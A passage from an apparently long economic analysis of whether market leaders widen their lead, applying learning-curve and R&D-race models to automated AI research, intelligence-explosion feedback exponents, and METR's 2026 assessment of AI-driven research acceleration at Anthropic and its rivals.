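- Improvement does not cost the leader much more than the laggard.

The last condition can easily fail. If the leader must pay 5 for its next improvement and the laggard only 1, the leader's net gain is 2.56 and the laggard's is 3.89. Athey and Schmutzler expect the condition to fail when a firm adopts a radically different technology, because its earlier experience may then be of little use. A leader is more likely to keep its advantage when each improvement builds on the previous one.

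Some investments don't meet the third condition. For example, a firm may invest by cutting its price, which often gives the other firm more reason to cut its own. Athey and Schmutzler show that myopic leaders can still invest more in this case if the other conditions hold and each firm's profit has a single peak as its own investment varies.

The analysis is harder when firms look ahead. If they must fix their research plans in advance, leaders still invest more under similar conditions. Athey and Schmutzler prove the same result for firms that can revise their plans when there are two of them, profits and investment costs are quadratic, and the final period is fixed. With three firms, one firm's investment can change how a second responds to a third. This can overturn the result if the firms are patient enough.

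Leaders can also have less reason to invest from the start. Athey and Schmutzler discuss a model by Beggs and Klemperer in which customers find it costly to switch suppliers. A firm with many loyal customers loses more revenue when it lowers its price to attract new ones, so the smaller firm cuts its price more and the gap tends to shrink.

### Choosing a different line of research

A lead can also grow when firms have fixed research budgets. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) assumes that two firms spend the same amount and that their total payoff never changes, so neither joint profits nor effort costs can favour the leader. Each firm chooses only which of two research paths to follow.

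If both firms take the same path, either both succeed or both fail. Cabral gives the example of two laboratories that test ceramics for use in superconductors, where the path is the choice of material. Their results are independent if they choose different materials.

A firm with a long lead gains little by extending it but loses a lot if its rival catches up, so it wants to take the same research path as the laggard and keep the gap the same. The laggard wants a different path, because it cannot catch up by matching the leader's results. When the paths are equally promising, each firm chooses at random so that its rival cannot predict its choice. When one path is slightly better, the leader takes it more often and the laggard less often. The laggard gives up some chance of success to avoid copying the leader, so the expected gap grows.

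Suppose a leader receives 1 per period, a laggard receives nothing, level firms receive 0.5 each, and the discount factor is 0.9. If one path succeeds 60% of the time and the other 50%, the leader takes the better path in 72% of periods and the laggard takes it in 28%. The expected gap grows by one step about every 23 periods.

Cabral proves increasing dominance when the paths are almost equally promising and the lead is long enough that the leader already receives its maximum payoff. The effect can then be very small. If the better path succeeds 52% of the time instead of 60%, the gap in the example takes about 535 periods to grow by one step. When the lead is short, the gap can shrink if firms are very impatient and each extra step of lead is worth more than the last. Cabral also proves versions of the result for leads of any length, but these require either that firms are very patient,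 or that they are very impatient and each extra step is worth less than the last.

He also says that if one path is much better, both firms will choose it. In the example, however, the laggard never commits to copying the leader, because it would then stay behind and earn nothing.

Cabral doubts that the result extends easily to more than two firms, and compares the model with sailing. In a two-boat race, the leader can protect its position by copying the other boat's course. With several boats, it may be unable to copy them all, and the best strategy is much harder to work out. His result also requires firms to choose their paths at the same time, without seeing each other's choices.

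### Working harder and achieving more

A leader can extend its lead by working harder than the laggard or by making more progress with the same effort. In Cabral's model, both firms make the same effort, but the leader succeeds more often because it takes the better path more often.

Learning can have a similar effect. A firm that has done more research may have better tools and know which approaches have failed, so its next project can achieve more for the same cost, even if the firm has no greater incentive to invest.

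In the last row of the three-state table, for example, the laggard works harder than the leader. Suppose that know-how makes each unit of the leader's effort 10% more effective. After both firms adjust, the leader's effort is 0.124 and the laggard's is 0.135, but the leader's effort is as effective as 0.137 would be without the know-how. Someone who compared only research budgets would wrongly conclude that the laggard was gaining ground.

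Doing more research does not guarantee a growing lead either. Athey and Schmutzler warn that if past improvements lose their value quickly enough, market shares can become equal even though the leader always invests more. Suppose the leader has 50 units of know-how and adds 5 per period, while the laggard has 20 and adds 4. If each firm loses 20% of its know-how every period, their stocks eventually settle at 25 and 20, and the leader's advantage falls from 30 units to 5.

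A leader may also run out of easy improvements before its rivals do. Its research then becomes more productive only if what it has learned more than makes up for the difficulty of the improvements that remain.

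## Whether automated AI research follows a learning curve

An AI laboratory may find research easier as its own systems do more of the work, even though the remaining improvements get harder. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which better AI systems enlarge the laboratory's effective research workforce, and the larger workforce builds still better systems. A manufacturer on a learning curve benefits from a similar loop, but several of the earlier theorems do not apply to the laboratory because it learns mostly by doing research, while the manufacturer learns by selling.

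### Research in place of sales

| | Learning-curve models | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| What adds to know-how | Each sale | Research by the laboratory's own systems, plus some learning from customers' use |
| Effect of one firm's gain on the other | The rival misses the sale and learns nothing | The rival's research continues |
| Where learning ends | At a known level of know-how | Probably somewhere, but nobody knows where |
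| What a low price brings | Experience | More users and their data, but often less profit |

Cabral and Riordan's theorem on increasing dominance assumes that exactly one firm learns in each period. It does not apply to AI laboratories, because two of them can make progress on the same day, whichever sells more. The research models in the previous section fit better, but Budd and colleagues' model tracks only the gap between the competitors. If a laboratory's speed depends on its own capability, the same gap can widen quickly at one level of capability and slowly at another.

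Dasgupta and Stiglitz's explanation of how a monopoly forms also does not apply here, because a laboratory with no customers can keep doing research as long as someone pays for it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that outside investors, not customers, finance most laboratory spending.

Laboratories do compete for some of what they need for research. Two laboratories can't use the same chip at the same time, and an experienced researcher usually works for only one of them. A leader that bought most of the available chips would keep its rival from gaining experience, much as a manufacturer does by winning a sale.

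The learning curve for AI research has no known bottom, which also affects Cabral and Riordan's proof that their market has a single equilibrium, because the proof works backwards from a known end point. A limit to AI progress probably exists, but it may be far away. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) treats the distance to the fundamental limits of computational efficiency as one of three factors that determine how far such an explosion would go.

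### What a price can still do

Sales still matter to a laboratory because they bring in money. One version of Cunningham and colleagues' model adds a loop in which better AI raises revenue, revenue pays for computing power and data, and these improve the AI. They point out that this loop can operate inside a single firm, which can buy more chips as it grows without driving up their price.

But a laboratory that pays for research out of its profits has less reason to cut prices than a manufacturer on a learning curve, because the price that brings in the most profit today also funds the most research.

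The laboratory no longer has an advantage-building motive for a low price, but it may still have an advantage-denying one, because a price cut can reduce its rival's research budget. In the earlier market with logit demand, a unit cost of 10 and σ equal to 1, two myopic firms each charge 12. If one cuts its price to 11.50, its own profit falls by about 7% and its rival's by 24%.

Learning from usage data would restore the advantage-building motive. If a laboratory improves its models by studying how customers use them, each sale adds to its know-how, and the earlier pricing rule applies to that part of its learning. Investors could have a similar effect by favouring the laboratory with the most users. The strength of the data effect is unknown, and Cunningham and colleagues found very few estimates even of how much laboratories spend on data.

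A laboratory that leads in research may not come to lead in sales. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help a laboratory improve its algorithms from the broad ones that are useful in the wider economy. If only the narrow capabilities start improving faster, a laboratory could extend its research lead without its revenue growing any faster.

### From a learning curve to a feedback exponent

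The two loops are easier to compare when both are written as a relation between capability and its rate of improvement. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the usual formula:

dA/dt = k · A^r

Here A is capability, k sets the pace, and r is the feedback exponent. If r is 1, capability grows exponentially. If r is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as capability rises. If r is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises with capability, and the formula reaches infinity on a finite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this. The formula could still describe a period of rapid growth before some limit slowed it.

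An ordinary learning curve has a strongly negative feedback exponent. Let A be productivity, the inverse of unit cost, and let b be the absolute value of the exponent η from the first section, so that A is proportional to e^b. If a firm sells the same amount each period, its know-how e grows by a constant amount each period, and the feedback exponent is 1 − 1/b. At a progress ratio of 0.85, b is 0.234 and the feedback exponent is about −3.3.

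If the product itself does the work that adds to know-how, e grows in proportion to A, and the feedback exponent becomes 2 − 1/b. This is above 1 only if b is above 1, which means that each doubling of accumulated research must more than double productivity (a progress ratio below 0.50).

Most progress ratios measured in industry are far above this threshold, but the ratio for AI research may be much closer to it. Cunningham and colleagues use estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year while research effort triples. These figures imply a progress ratio of about 0.50.

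That estimate is uncertain. Estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency in the listed sources range from 1.5 times, for the first stage of training at small scale, to 10 times, for the whole training process. With the same growth in research effort, the implied progress ratio would range from 0.77 to 0.23. The problem with fitted learning curves also remains, because research effort has risen along with many other things that could have improved AI.

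### Two laboratories three months apart

Suppose two identical laboratories follow Ord's formula, with k equal to 1 and time measured in years. The laggard starts with a capability of 1, and the leader started from the same level three months earlier. The table shows the leader's capability divided by the laggard's.

| Feedback exponent | At the laggard's start | After 1 year | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
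| 0.5 | 1.27 | 1.17 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| 1.5 | 1.31 | 1.78 | 4.00 |

The leader is three months ahead throughout. At an exponent of 1.5, the ratio of the leader's capability to the laggard's rises, and after eighteen months the leader has a capability of 64 and the laggard 16. At an exponent of 0.5, the ratio falls, although the absolute difference in capability grows from 0.27 to 0.45.

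Ord warns that faster AI progress could widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, making it more likely that the winner takes all. A one-off increase in pace can widen the gap even if the exponent is only 1. Davidson and Houlden estimate a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of progress at the current rate into one. If both laboratories in the example worked three times as fast, a three-month lead would give the leader 2.12 times the laggard's capability instead of 1.28 times, and that ratio would then stay constant.

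If capability has a limit, the laggard eventually catches up. Suppose the exponent is 1.5 and neither laboratory can exceed a capability of 16. The leader reaches the limit after fifteen months, when the ratio of its capability to the laggard's is 2.25. The laggard reaches the limit three months later, and the ratio falls to 1. With a limit of 64, the ratio would peak at 4.

On the fifteen-unit learning curve from the first section, the cost gap shrinks from the start. If both firms gain one unit of know-how a month and the leader is three months ahead, the laggard's cost is 1.38 times the leader's at first, 1.09 times after six months, and equal after fourteen months.

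The laggard can also catch up by working faster. If its k is 25% higher, perhaps because it has more computing power, it makes up the three months in exactly one year at any of the three exponents. At an exponent of 0.5 or 1, even a slightly faster laggard eventually catches up. At 1.5, it must be more than 14% faster to catch up before the leader's capability becomes infinite in the formula.

The formula assumes that each improvement speeds up research immediately, but a laboratory must usually train a new model before it can use the improvement. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. He shows that capability cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero.

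A fixed generation time also slows the growth of the gap. If the exponent is 1.5 but each laboratory works at a constant speed for three months before its improvements take effect, the ratio rises from 1.25 to 1.42 after a year and 1.62 after eighteen months. The continuous formula gives a ratio of 4 at eighteen months.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which discoveries in one research sector raise productivity in others and higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes faster than exponential if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

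Ord explains how automation changes the exponent in a simple version of this model. Let A be the research AI can do per unit of computing power, with the amount of computing power fixed. If AI does all the research, the feedback exponent is

r = 1 + λ − β

The parameter λ measures how much extra research labour speeds up progress. It is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The parameter β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. The exponent is above 1 only if λ is larger than β. With λ at 0.7, a β of 1.2 gives an exponent of 0.5, and a β of 0.2 gives 1.5.

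Several sectors can accelerate together even if none could do so alone. Suppose a 1% improvement in software raises the rate of software progress by 0.7% and the rate of hardware progress by 0.4%, while a 1% improvement in hardware raises the rate of hardware progress by 0.7% and the rate of software progress by 0.4%. The exponent is then 0.7 for each sector alone but 1.1 when both improve together. Davidson and colleagues run a simulation based on trends in AI progress, assuming full automation of software research and 5% automation of the work in other sectors. In the simulation, growth becomes infinite, a point called a singularity, within six years.

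*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) applies a similar idea to organizations that share improvements. The whole field can accelerate even if no single organization could accelerate alone. If two laboratories affect each other as software and hardware do in the example, the exponent for their shared progress is 0.7 + 0.4, or 1.1. But the exponent for the difference between them is 0.7 − 0.4, or 0.3, so the leader's advantage shrinks as the field accelerates.

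The models by Davidson and colleagues and by Cunningham and colleagues describe total progress and include no competing laboratories, so they cannot show whether a leader will pull away. They can still help determine whether a laboratory's own exponent is likely to exceed 1.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether AI progress could now keep accelerating without more people or computing power. They multiply three quantities:

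- **The return to research**, which they set at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year.
- **The effect of better AI on research effort**, which is the least certain of the three.
- **The effect of better algorithms on capability**, which they put at about 6.5. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. A 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the index by about 0.065 points.

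The product exceeds 1 if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so it would meet this condition if switching to it made the laboratory's research about 15% more productive.

The actual gain appears to be smaller. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive while its models gained 16 points. Even if this were true of research as a whole, the gain would be only about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is probably too high. They conclude that the loop cannot yet sustain itself, although it seems to be getting stronger.

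At 9% per point, the product is about 0.56, and the loop still amplifies progress from other sources. A permanent 1% increase in research effort from outside the loop would eventually raise algorithmic efficiency by about 2.3%, compared with 1% without feedback.

The conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate the paper lists, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, and the loop would already sustain itself at a gain of 9% per point. But if AI has only doubled researchers' productivity, the gain is about 4% per point, below both thresholds. In a note for METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, two of the paper's nine authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

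### A model of the gap

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models the gap itself. The report, which the research organization RAND published in February 2026, follows a leader and a follower, each an economic bloc that could be a single country. It uses three equations:

Δẋ = φ + λx · Δx + β · Δz̄

Δż = ξ + ρ · Δx + λz · Δz − τ · max(Δz − Δh, 0)

Δḣ = ψ + μ · Δy + λh · Δh

The gaps are in technology (Δx), deployment of AI (Δz), hardware (Δh) and income (Δy), all measured in logarithms. A dot marks a gap's rate of change. Δz̄ is the deployment gap that the leader's hardware allows, the smaller of Δz and Δh. The terms φ, ξ and ψ give the leader a head start that lasts 3 to 24 months and then fades.

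| Parameter | What it measures | Range tested |
|---|---|---|
| λx | Whether a technology gap widens by itself (positive) or closes (negative) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How fast a deployment gap closes by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast a hardware gap closes by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much the leader learns from wider deployment | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology increases deployment | 0 to 1 |
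| μ | How much higher income increases hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage limits deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |

In this model, β is the strength of learning by doing, which is not what β means in Ord's formula. Sytsma notes that there is no historical evidence for how large this strength would be in a contest over advanced AI.

If two laboratories share no knowledge and the gap between them is small, the parameter λx equals (r − 1) times their current growth rate, where r is the feedback exponent. An exponent above 1 therefore makes λx positive. In the three-month example with an exponent of 1.5, λx starts at about 0.5, the top of Sytsma's range, and reaches about 1 after a year. Sytsma keeps λx constant within each simulation.

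A lead can grow in this model even if λx is negative. With enough hardware, better technology leads to wider deployment, which improves the technology. The gap widens if β · ρ exceeds λx · λz. For example, if λx and λz are both −0.2, the gap widens when β and ρ are both 0.21.

When hardware is scarce, the leader can spend its higher income on more hardware. With rapid investment, the gap widens if β · μ is greater than λx · (λh + μ). If λx and λh are both −0.2, β must exceed 0.2 when μ is 0.1, and 0.6 when μ is 0.05.

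Sytsma simulated thousands of parameter combinations, drawing each value evenly from its range. The table shows the results after twenty years for the shortest and longest head starts. In the remaining simulations, the system favours a widening gap, but the leader's income does not reach 100 times the follower's.

| Head start | How quickly investment responds | System favours a closing gap | Leader has at least 100 times the follower's income |
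|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Slowly | 24% | 39% |
| 3 months | Quickly | 20% | 46% |
| 24 months | Slowly | 20% | 58% |
| 24 months | Quickly | 22% | 62% |

A longer head start makes an extreme gap more likely but barely changes how often the system tends toward convergence. About 96% of the 100-fold gaps occur when λx is positive. Almost all the others come from spending income on hardware. Only two gaps come from deployment and learning alone, because a leader that keeps expanding deployment usually runs short of hardware.

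These percentages depend on the range assumed for λx and are not forecasts. That range makes λx positive in five-eighths of the draws, and any positive value is enough to make the model favour a widening gap. Sytsma set the upper limit of 0.5 partly by assuming that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up from automated research after knowledge spreads. If it kept only a tenth, the same calculation would give 0.21. The calculation also measures how fast the logarithmic gap grows, which equals λx only when the leader's technology is already 2.7 times as good as the follower's.

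The model's two blocs are rivals, but neither sets prices or changes its research effort in response to the other, so the model has no counterpart to a laggard that cuts its price to catch up. Sytsma does test policies that the follower could adopt once the leader's income is five times its own. A strong attempt to slow the leader's research and restrict its hardware prevents a 100-fold gap in 12% of cases with a positive λx and in 93% of other cases.

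How fast the gap grows could help a follower tell these cases apart. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a shorter article with the same title, gives a median time to a 100-fold gap of about 10 years when λx is positive and about 14.5 years when it is not.

### Harder ideas and limited computing power

In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, each improvement has required more research effort than the last. Cunningham and colleagues cite this as evidence that past discoveries don't make new ones easy enough to sustain acceleration. Studies of software and AI algorithms reach the same conclusion when they leave out other feedback loops. Davidson and colleagues reply that automation adds such loops, because better AI increases the supply of research labour as ideas become harder to find.

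More research labour may not help if AI can do only some of the work. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each account for half the computing cost. If AI makes one almost free but can't improve the other, the total cost falls by almost half and then stops falling. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration in progress a growth spurt.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects to models in which enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. These models imply that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Running more copies of a system does not help with a task that none of them can do, so the paper separates the share of research tasks AI can do from how much it can do per unit of computing power.

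Computing power may also run short because researchers need it to test their ideas. If a laboratory has ten times as many ideas but can run only as many experiments as before, most of the ideas go untested. Davidson and colleagues find, however, that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough.

Some algorithms are useful only with more computing power. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, capability cannot exceed the square of the computing power used for training, however good the algorithms become. Two laboratories with equal computing power would then eventually reach the same capability, while a laboratory with twice as much as its rival would end up with four times the capability. Past algorithms may have depended on scale only because researchers expected computing power to keep growing. In that case, they could look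 for different algorithms if the growth stopped.

Feedback loops can also increase computing power. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates a chance of about 50% that better software alone could sustain accelerating progress, compared with about 65% for better chip technology and 80% for greater chip production. But chipmakers can sell to both the leader and the laggard, so the chip loops could speed up AI progress without widening the gap between laboratories.

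## What the record of the AI laboratories shows

Automation widens a leading laboratory's advantage only if it speeds up the leader's research more than its rivals'. Most of the public evidence concerns only whether research has sped up at all, and much of it comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

### How much of the work AI does

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. It uses a scale from the research organization Epoch AI that runs from level 0, where people work without AI, to level 5, where AI works alone. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, Claude "leads" a task at level 4, where it completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, where AI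 does at least large parts of a task under close direction, but none was at level 5.

The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic made the index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and other documents and grouped them into 542 categories. Claude then studied how staff carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. The levels therefore depend on how well Claude judges its own contribution.

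The index also doesn't measure speed. If every task used to take the same amount of time and Claude now did its 26% of them instantly, the work as a whole would go about 35% faster. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most other tasks, or smaller, because people must check what it does.

Anthropic's agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* The share of interactive sessions that staff use to set up and supervise AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* that code review has become a constraint too.

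In September, OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and choose what to study. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

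### Whether research became faster

The most dramatic figures, which measure code output, are the least informative. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each added more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to the company filing that Rai describes in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. But AI makes code easy to produce, and more code does not mean proportionally more progress. When the increase was eightfold, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstated the true gain.

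Staff estimates have a similar problem. The Indian Express reports, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that in October employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. A few months earlier, with a model called Claude Mythos 5, they had reported half that gain. These figures come partly from informal polls on the company's Slack. In May, METR (2026) had objected to an earlier Anthropic survey because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

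Outsiders have made much lower estimates. When staff reported a fourfold gain from an earlier version of Mythos, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* put the true effect at about 1.55, as if each researcher worked 55% faster, but described this as a low-confidence guess. If the gain over the same 16 points on the capabilities index was 1.55 instead of 4, the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues in the previous section would show research productivity rising by less than 3% per point, compared with the 15% needed for the feedback loop to sustain itself.

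A large gain on individual tasks can produce a modest gain overall. Suppose AI makes 55% of research work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. Research as a whole then goes only about twice as fast, because the unchanged part takes up most of the remaining time.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also concluded that progress had roughly doubled in pace, at least on well-specified tasks, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The assessment drew on about fifteen interviews and eleven weeks of work with the company's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

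The system card that Anthropic published in September with Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling of pace due to AI. That finding is closer than it seems to METR's estimate that the pace has about doubled, because the system card's test counted only acceleration caused by AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR guessed AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, that share corresponds to a factor of 1.8, which is less than a doubling.

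Earlier, in a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration.

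METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the speed-up. AI assistance is therefore the most likely main cause, but METR's attribution to AI is a judgement, and other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports two of METR's own reservations about the index. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and performance on these may be improving faster than on other tasks. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster.

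Nobody outside the company can fully check the result, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including parts of the analysis of what might slow progress. METR saw no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck in the next twelve months, but it was not confident in this conclusion and had changed its mind several times during the work. METR also understood that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

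### Whether Anthropic accelerated more than its rivals

A laboratory that speeds up widens its lead only if the others speed up less. When METR included models from all developers, it found that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.4 instead of 1.9. The difference may mean that Anthropic gained on its rivals, but METR offered two other explanations, which Bot Mutiny summarizes. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than those of other developers.

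A company that starts behind can also accelerate by catching up. Claude Mythos Preview scored far above Anthropic's previous trend, and *Over eight months of progress in two* treated the jump as a possible sign of a lasting change in pace. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, raised the possibility that Anthropic was catching up, since it had been behind on the index before. Todd also noted that Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested a much larger model. METR's later finding on training compute makes a larger training budget a less likely explanation for the year as a whole. Catching up remains possible, and would mean that the gap between laboratories narrowed while Anthropic sped up.

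More than one firm shared in some of the field's acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in September 2024. By January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released one that anyone could download, along with a paper on how it trained the model.

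### Who leads, and for how long

The leader in public rankings changes often. Epoch AI counts 17 changes of leader on its capabilities index between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader held first place for about seven weeks. If the most advanced laboratory were pulling away, it should hold first place for longer and longer.

Differences in quality at the top were also small. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings from the Arena leaderboard, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026, Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. By the usual chess-rating formula, Anthropic's model would win about 53% of votes against OpenAI's and about 61% against DeepSeek's, which had 1,424 points. Price plays no part in these votes, so they do not translate directly into market shares.

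The gap between the best models and the best open models, which anyone can download and run, has grown a little. Epoch AI estimated that open models were about three months behind up to October 2025 and have been about four months behind since January 2026. By the Stanford report's measure, the best closed model's advantage over the best open one rose from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3% in March 2026.

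A lag in months can understate how much the gap in capability has grown. If the whole field now improves 1.4 times as fast as it used to, a four-month lag equals 5.6 months of progress at the old pace. An increase in the lag from three months to four would then mean that the gap had nearly doubled.

Open models are also an imperfect proxy for laggards in general. Some companies that could compete at the frontier keep their models closed, and a company may publish a weaker model while keeping a better one private.

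### What public rankings miss

Public rankings record when companies release models, which may be long after they have built them. Suppose laboratory A is always three months ahead of laboratory B. They take turns releasing models, and each releases a new one every four months. B releases each model as soon as it is built, while A first uses each model internally for three months. The table measures capability in months of progress.

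| Month | A's internal level | B's internal level | A's best public model | B's best public model | Public leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 3 | B |
| 8 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 3 | A |
| 10 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 7 | B |
| 12 | 12 | 9 | 9 | 7 | A |

The public lead switches between A and B every two months, although A is never behind. With this release schedule, A could be almost five months ahead and still lose first place every time B releases a model. If A released its models as soon as it had them, B could take first place only when A's true lead was less than two months.

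Delays of this length do occur. The Indian Express lists three unreleased Anthropic models in METR's report. The first finished training in July and the last in September or October, so when METR published its findings in November, the first had been available inside the company for at least three months. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report that such early internal use is common, based on a workshop with researchers from leading AI companies. They warn that progress could speed up enormously inside a company with few outward signs.

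The unreleased models also raised the estimate of Anthropic's pace. The company's system card for its Haiku 5.5 model gave an acceleration of 1.7, and METR's figure rose to 1.9 because it included newer models. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still see one jump at Mythos and no other change in pace.

But METR's assessment covers only one company. OpenAI and Google may also have unreleased models, so evidence that Anthropic is moving faster does not show that its internal lead is longer. A comparison would need scores for each laboratory's best internal model on the same tests and the same dates. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, which makes even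 public models harder to compare.

### How long gains stay private

Know-how can reach a rival through published methods, employees who change jobs, or the models themselves. In distillation, a rival trains its own model on the answers that a stronger one gives to customers. A rival can also learn that an approach works without learning all the details. OpenAI did not publish the full method behind its first reasoning model, but other companies learned from the release that the approach was worth pursuing.

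Keeping a model private prevents outsiders from distilling it and hides which approaches have succeeded, but it does not stop employees from leaving. If a laboratory uses a model internally for three months and followers need another four months after its release to match it, the laboratory has that level of capability to itself for seven months.

Anthropic evidently believes that it has know-how worth protecting. It told METR that it had redacted confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, gave a similar explanation in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He described the details as commercially sensitive and feared that they would show others how to go faster. If he is right, some of the gain from automation is private for now, and disclosure would help the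 laggards. But a company has ordinary commercial reasons to keep such information secret, whether or not rivals could use it.

The computing power a follower used is a better clue to how much it copied than its lag behind the leader. The lag does not show how much it copied, because the follower may have made the same discoveries independently or bought enough computing power to do without them. The previous section cited estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, or at most ten. Over four months, the requirement would fall to 69% of the original at the threefold rate and 46% at the tenfold rate. A follower that matched the leader after four months with only a tenth of the computing power would have improved much faster than these averages. Distillation could explain that, but so could an unusually good idea of the follower's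 own, or a model that does well on tests and less well elsewhere.

These rates are for the best available methods, and a follower may improve at a different rate. It can skip the leader's failed experiments and concentrate on reproducing a result it knows is possible. Researchers would need data on each laboratory's research effort to estimate leakage as Irwin and Klenow did for chips, and most of that data is confidential.

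### Whether revenue pays for a longer lead

Anthropic's revenue has grown far faster than its staff. Rai reports that revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 86 times its level in the last quarter of 2024, so it doubled about every three months. The number of employees rose a little more than fivefold.

In the filing, made before its first public sale of shares, Anthropic told investors that its internal use of Claude was "further strengthening our leadership position". A company selling shares has a strong incentive to present its lead as lasting. But the filing also contains a useful measure of how much the company invests in this loop. In April 2026, the value of Claude usage inside Anthropic, at the prices customers pay, exceeded the company's monthly spending on staff, excluding payments in shares, for the first time. Between January and September, this value rose more than 250-fold.

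Customer prices differ from costs, so Anthropic may spend much less on internal use. But those prices approximate the revenue the company gives up if it could have sold the same computing power. A laboratory that is short of chips may have to sell less so that its own researchers can use more, which reverses the trade-off in the learning-curve models.

Revenue has probably helped Anthropic keep expanding its computing power. It did not produce the recent acceleration by making training compute grow faster, since METR ruled that out, but it could have contributed in other ways, for example by paying for more experiments or more internal use of AI. Anthropic's figures fit the loop in Sytsma's model in which income pays for more hardware, but a company's revenue can rise sharply while its rivals' does too. The gap depends on how much more the leader can spend than the laggard, and how much progress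 the extra money buys.

### Whether laggards cut their prices

In the pricing models, a laggard catches up by accepting a lower markup to gain experience. With the leading AI models so close in quality, the Stanford report predicts that competition will shift towards cost, reliability and performance in particular fields, which would be consistent with lower markups. But a fall in list prices is weak evidence of lower markups, because the cost of running a model of a given quality also falls.

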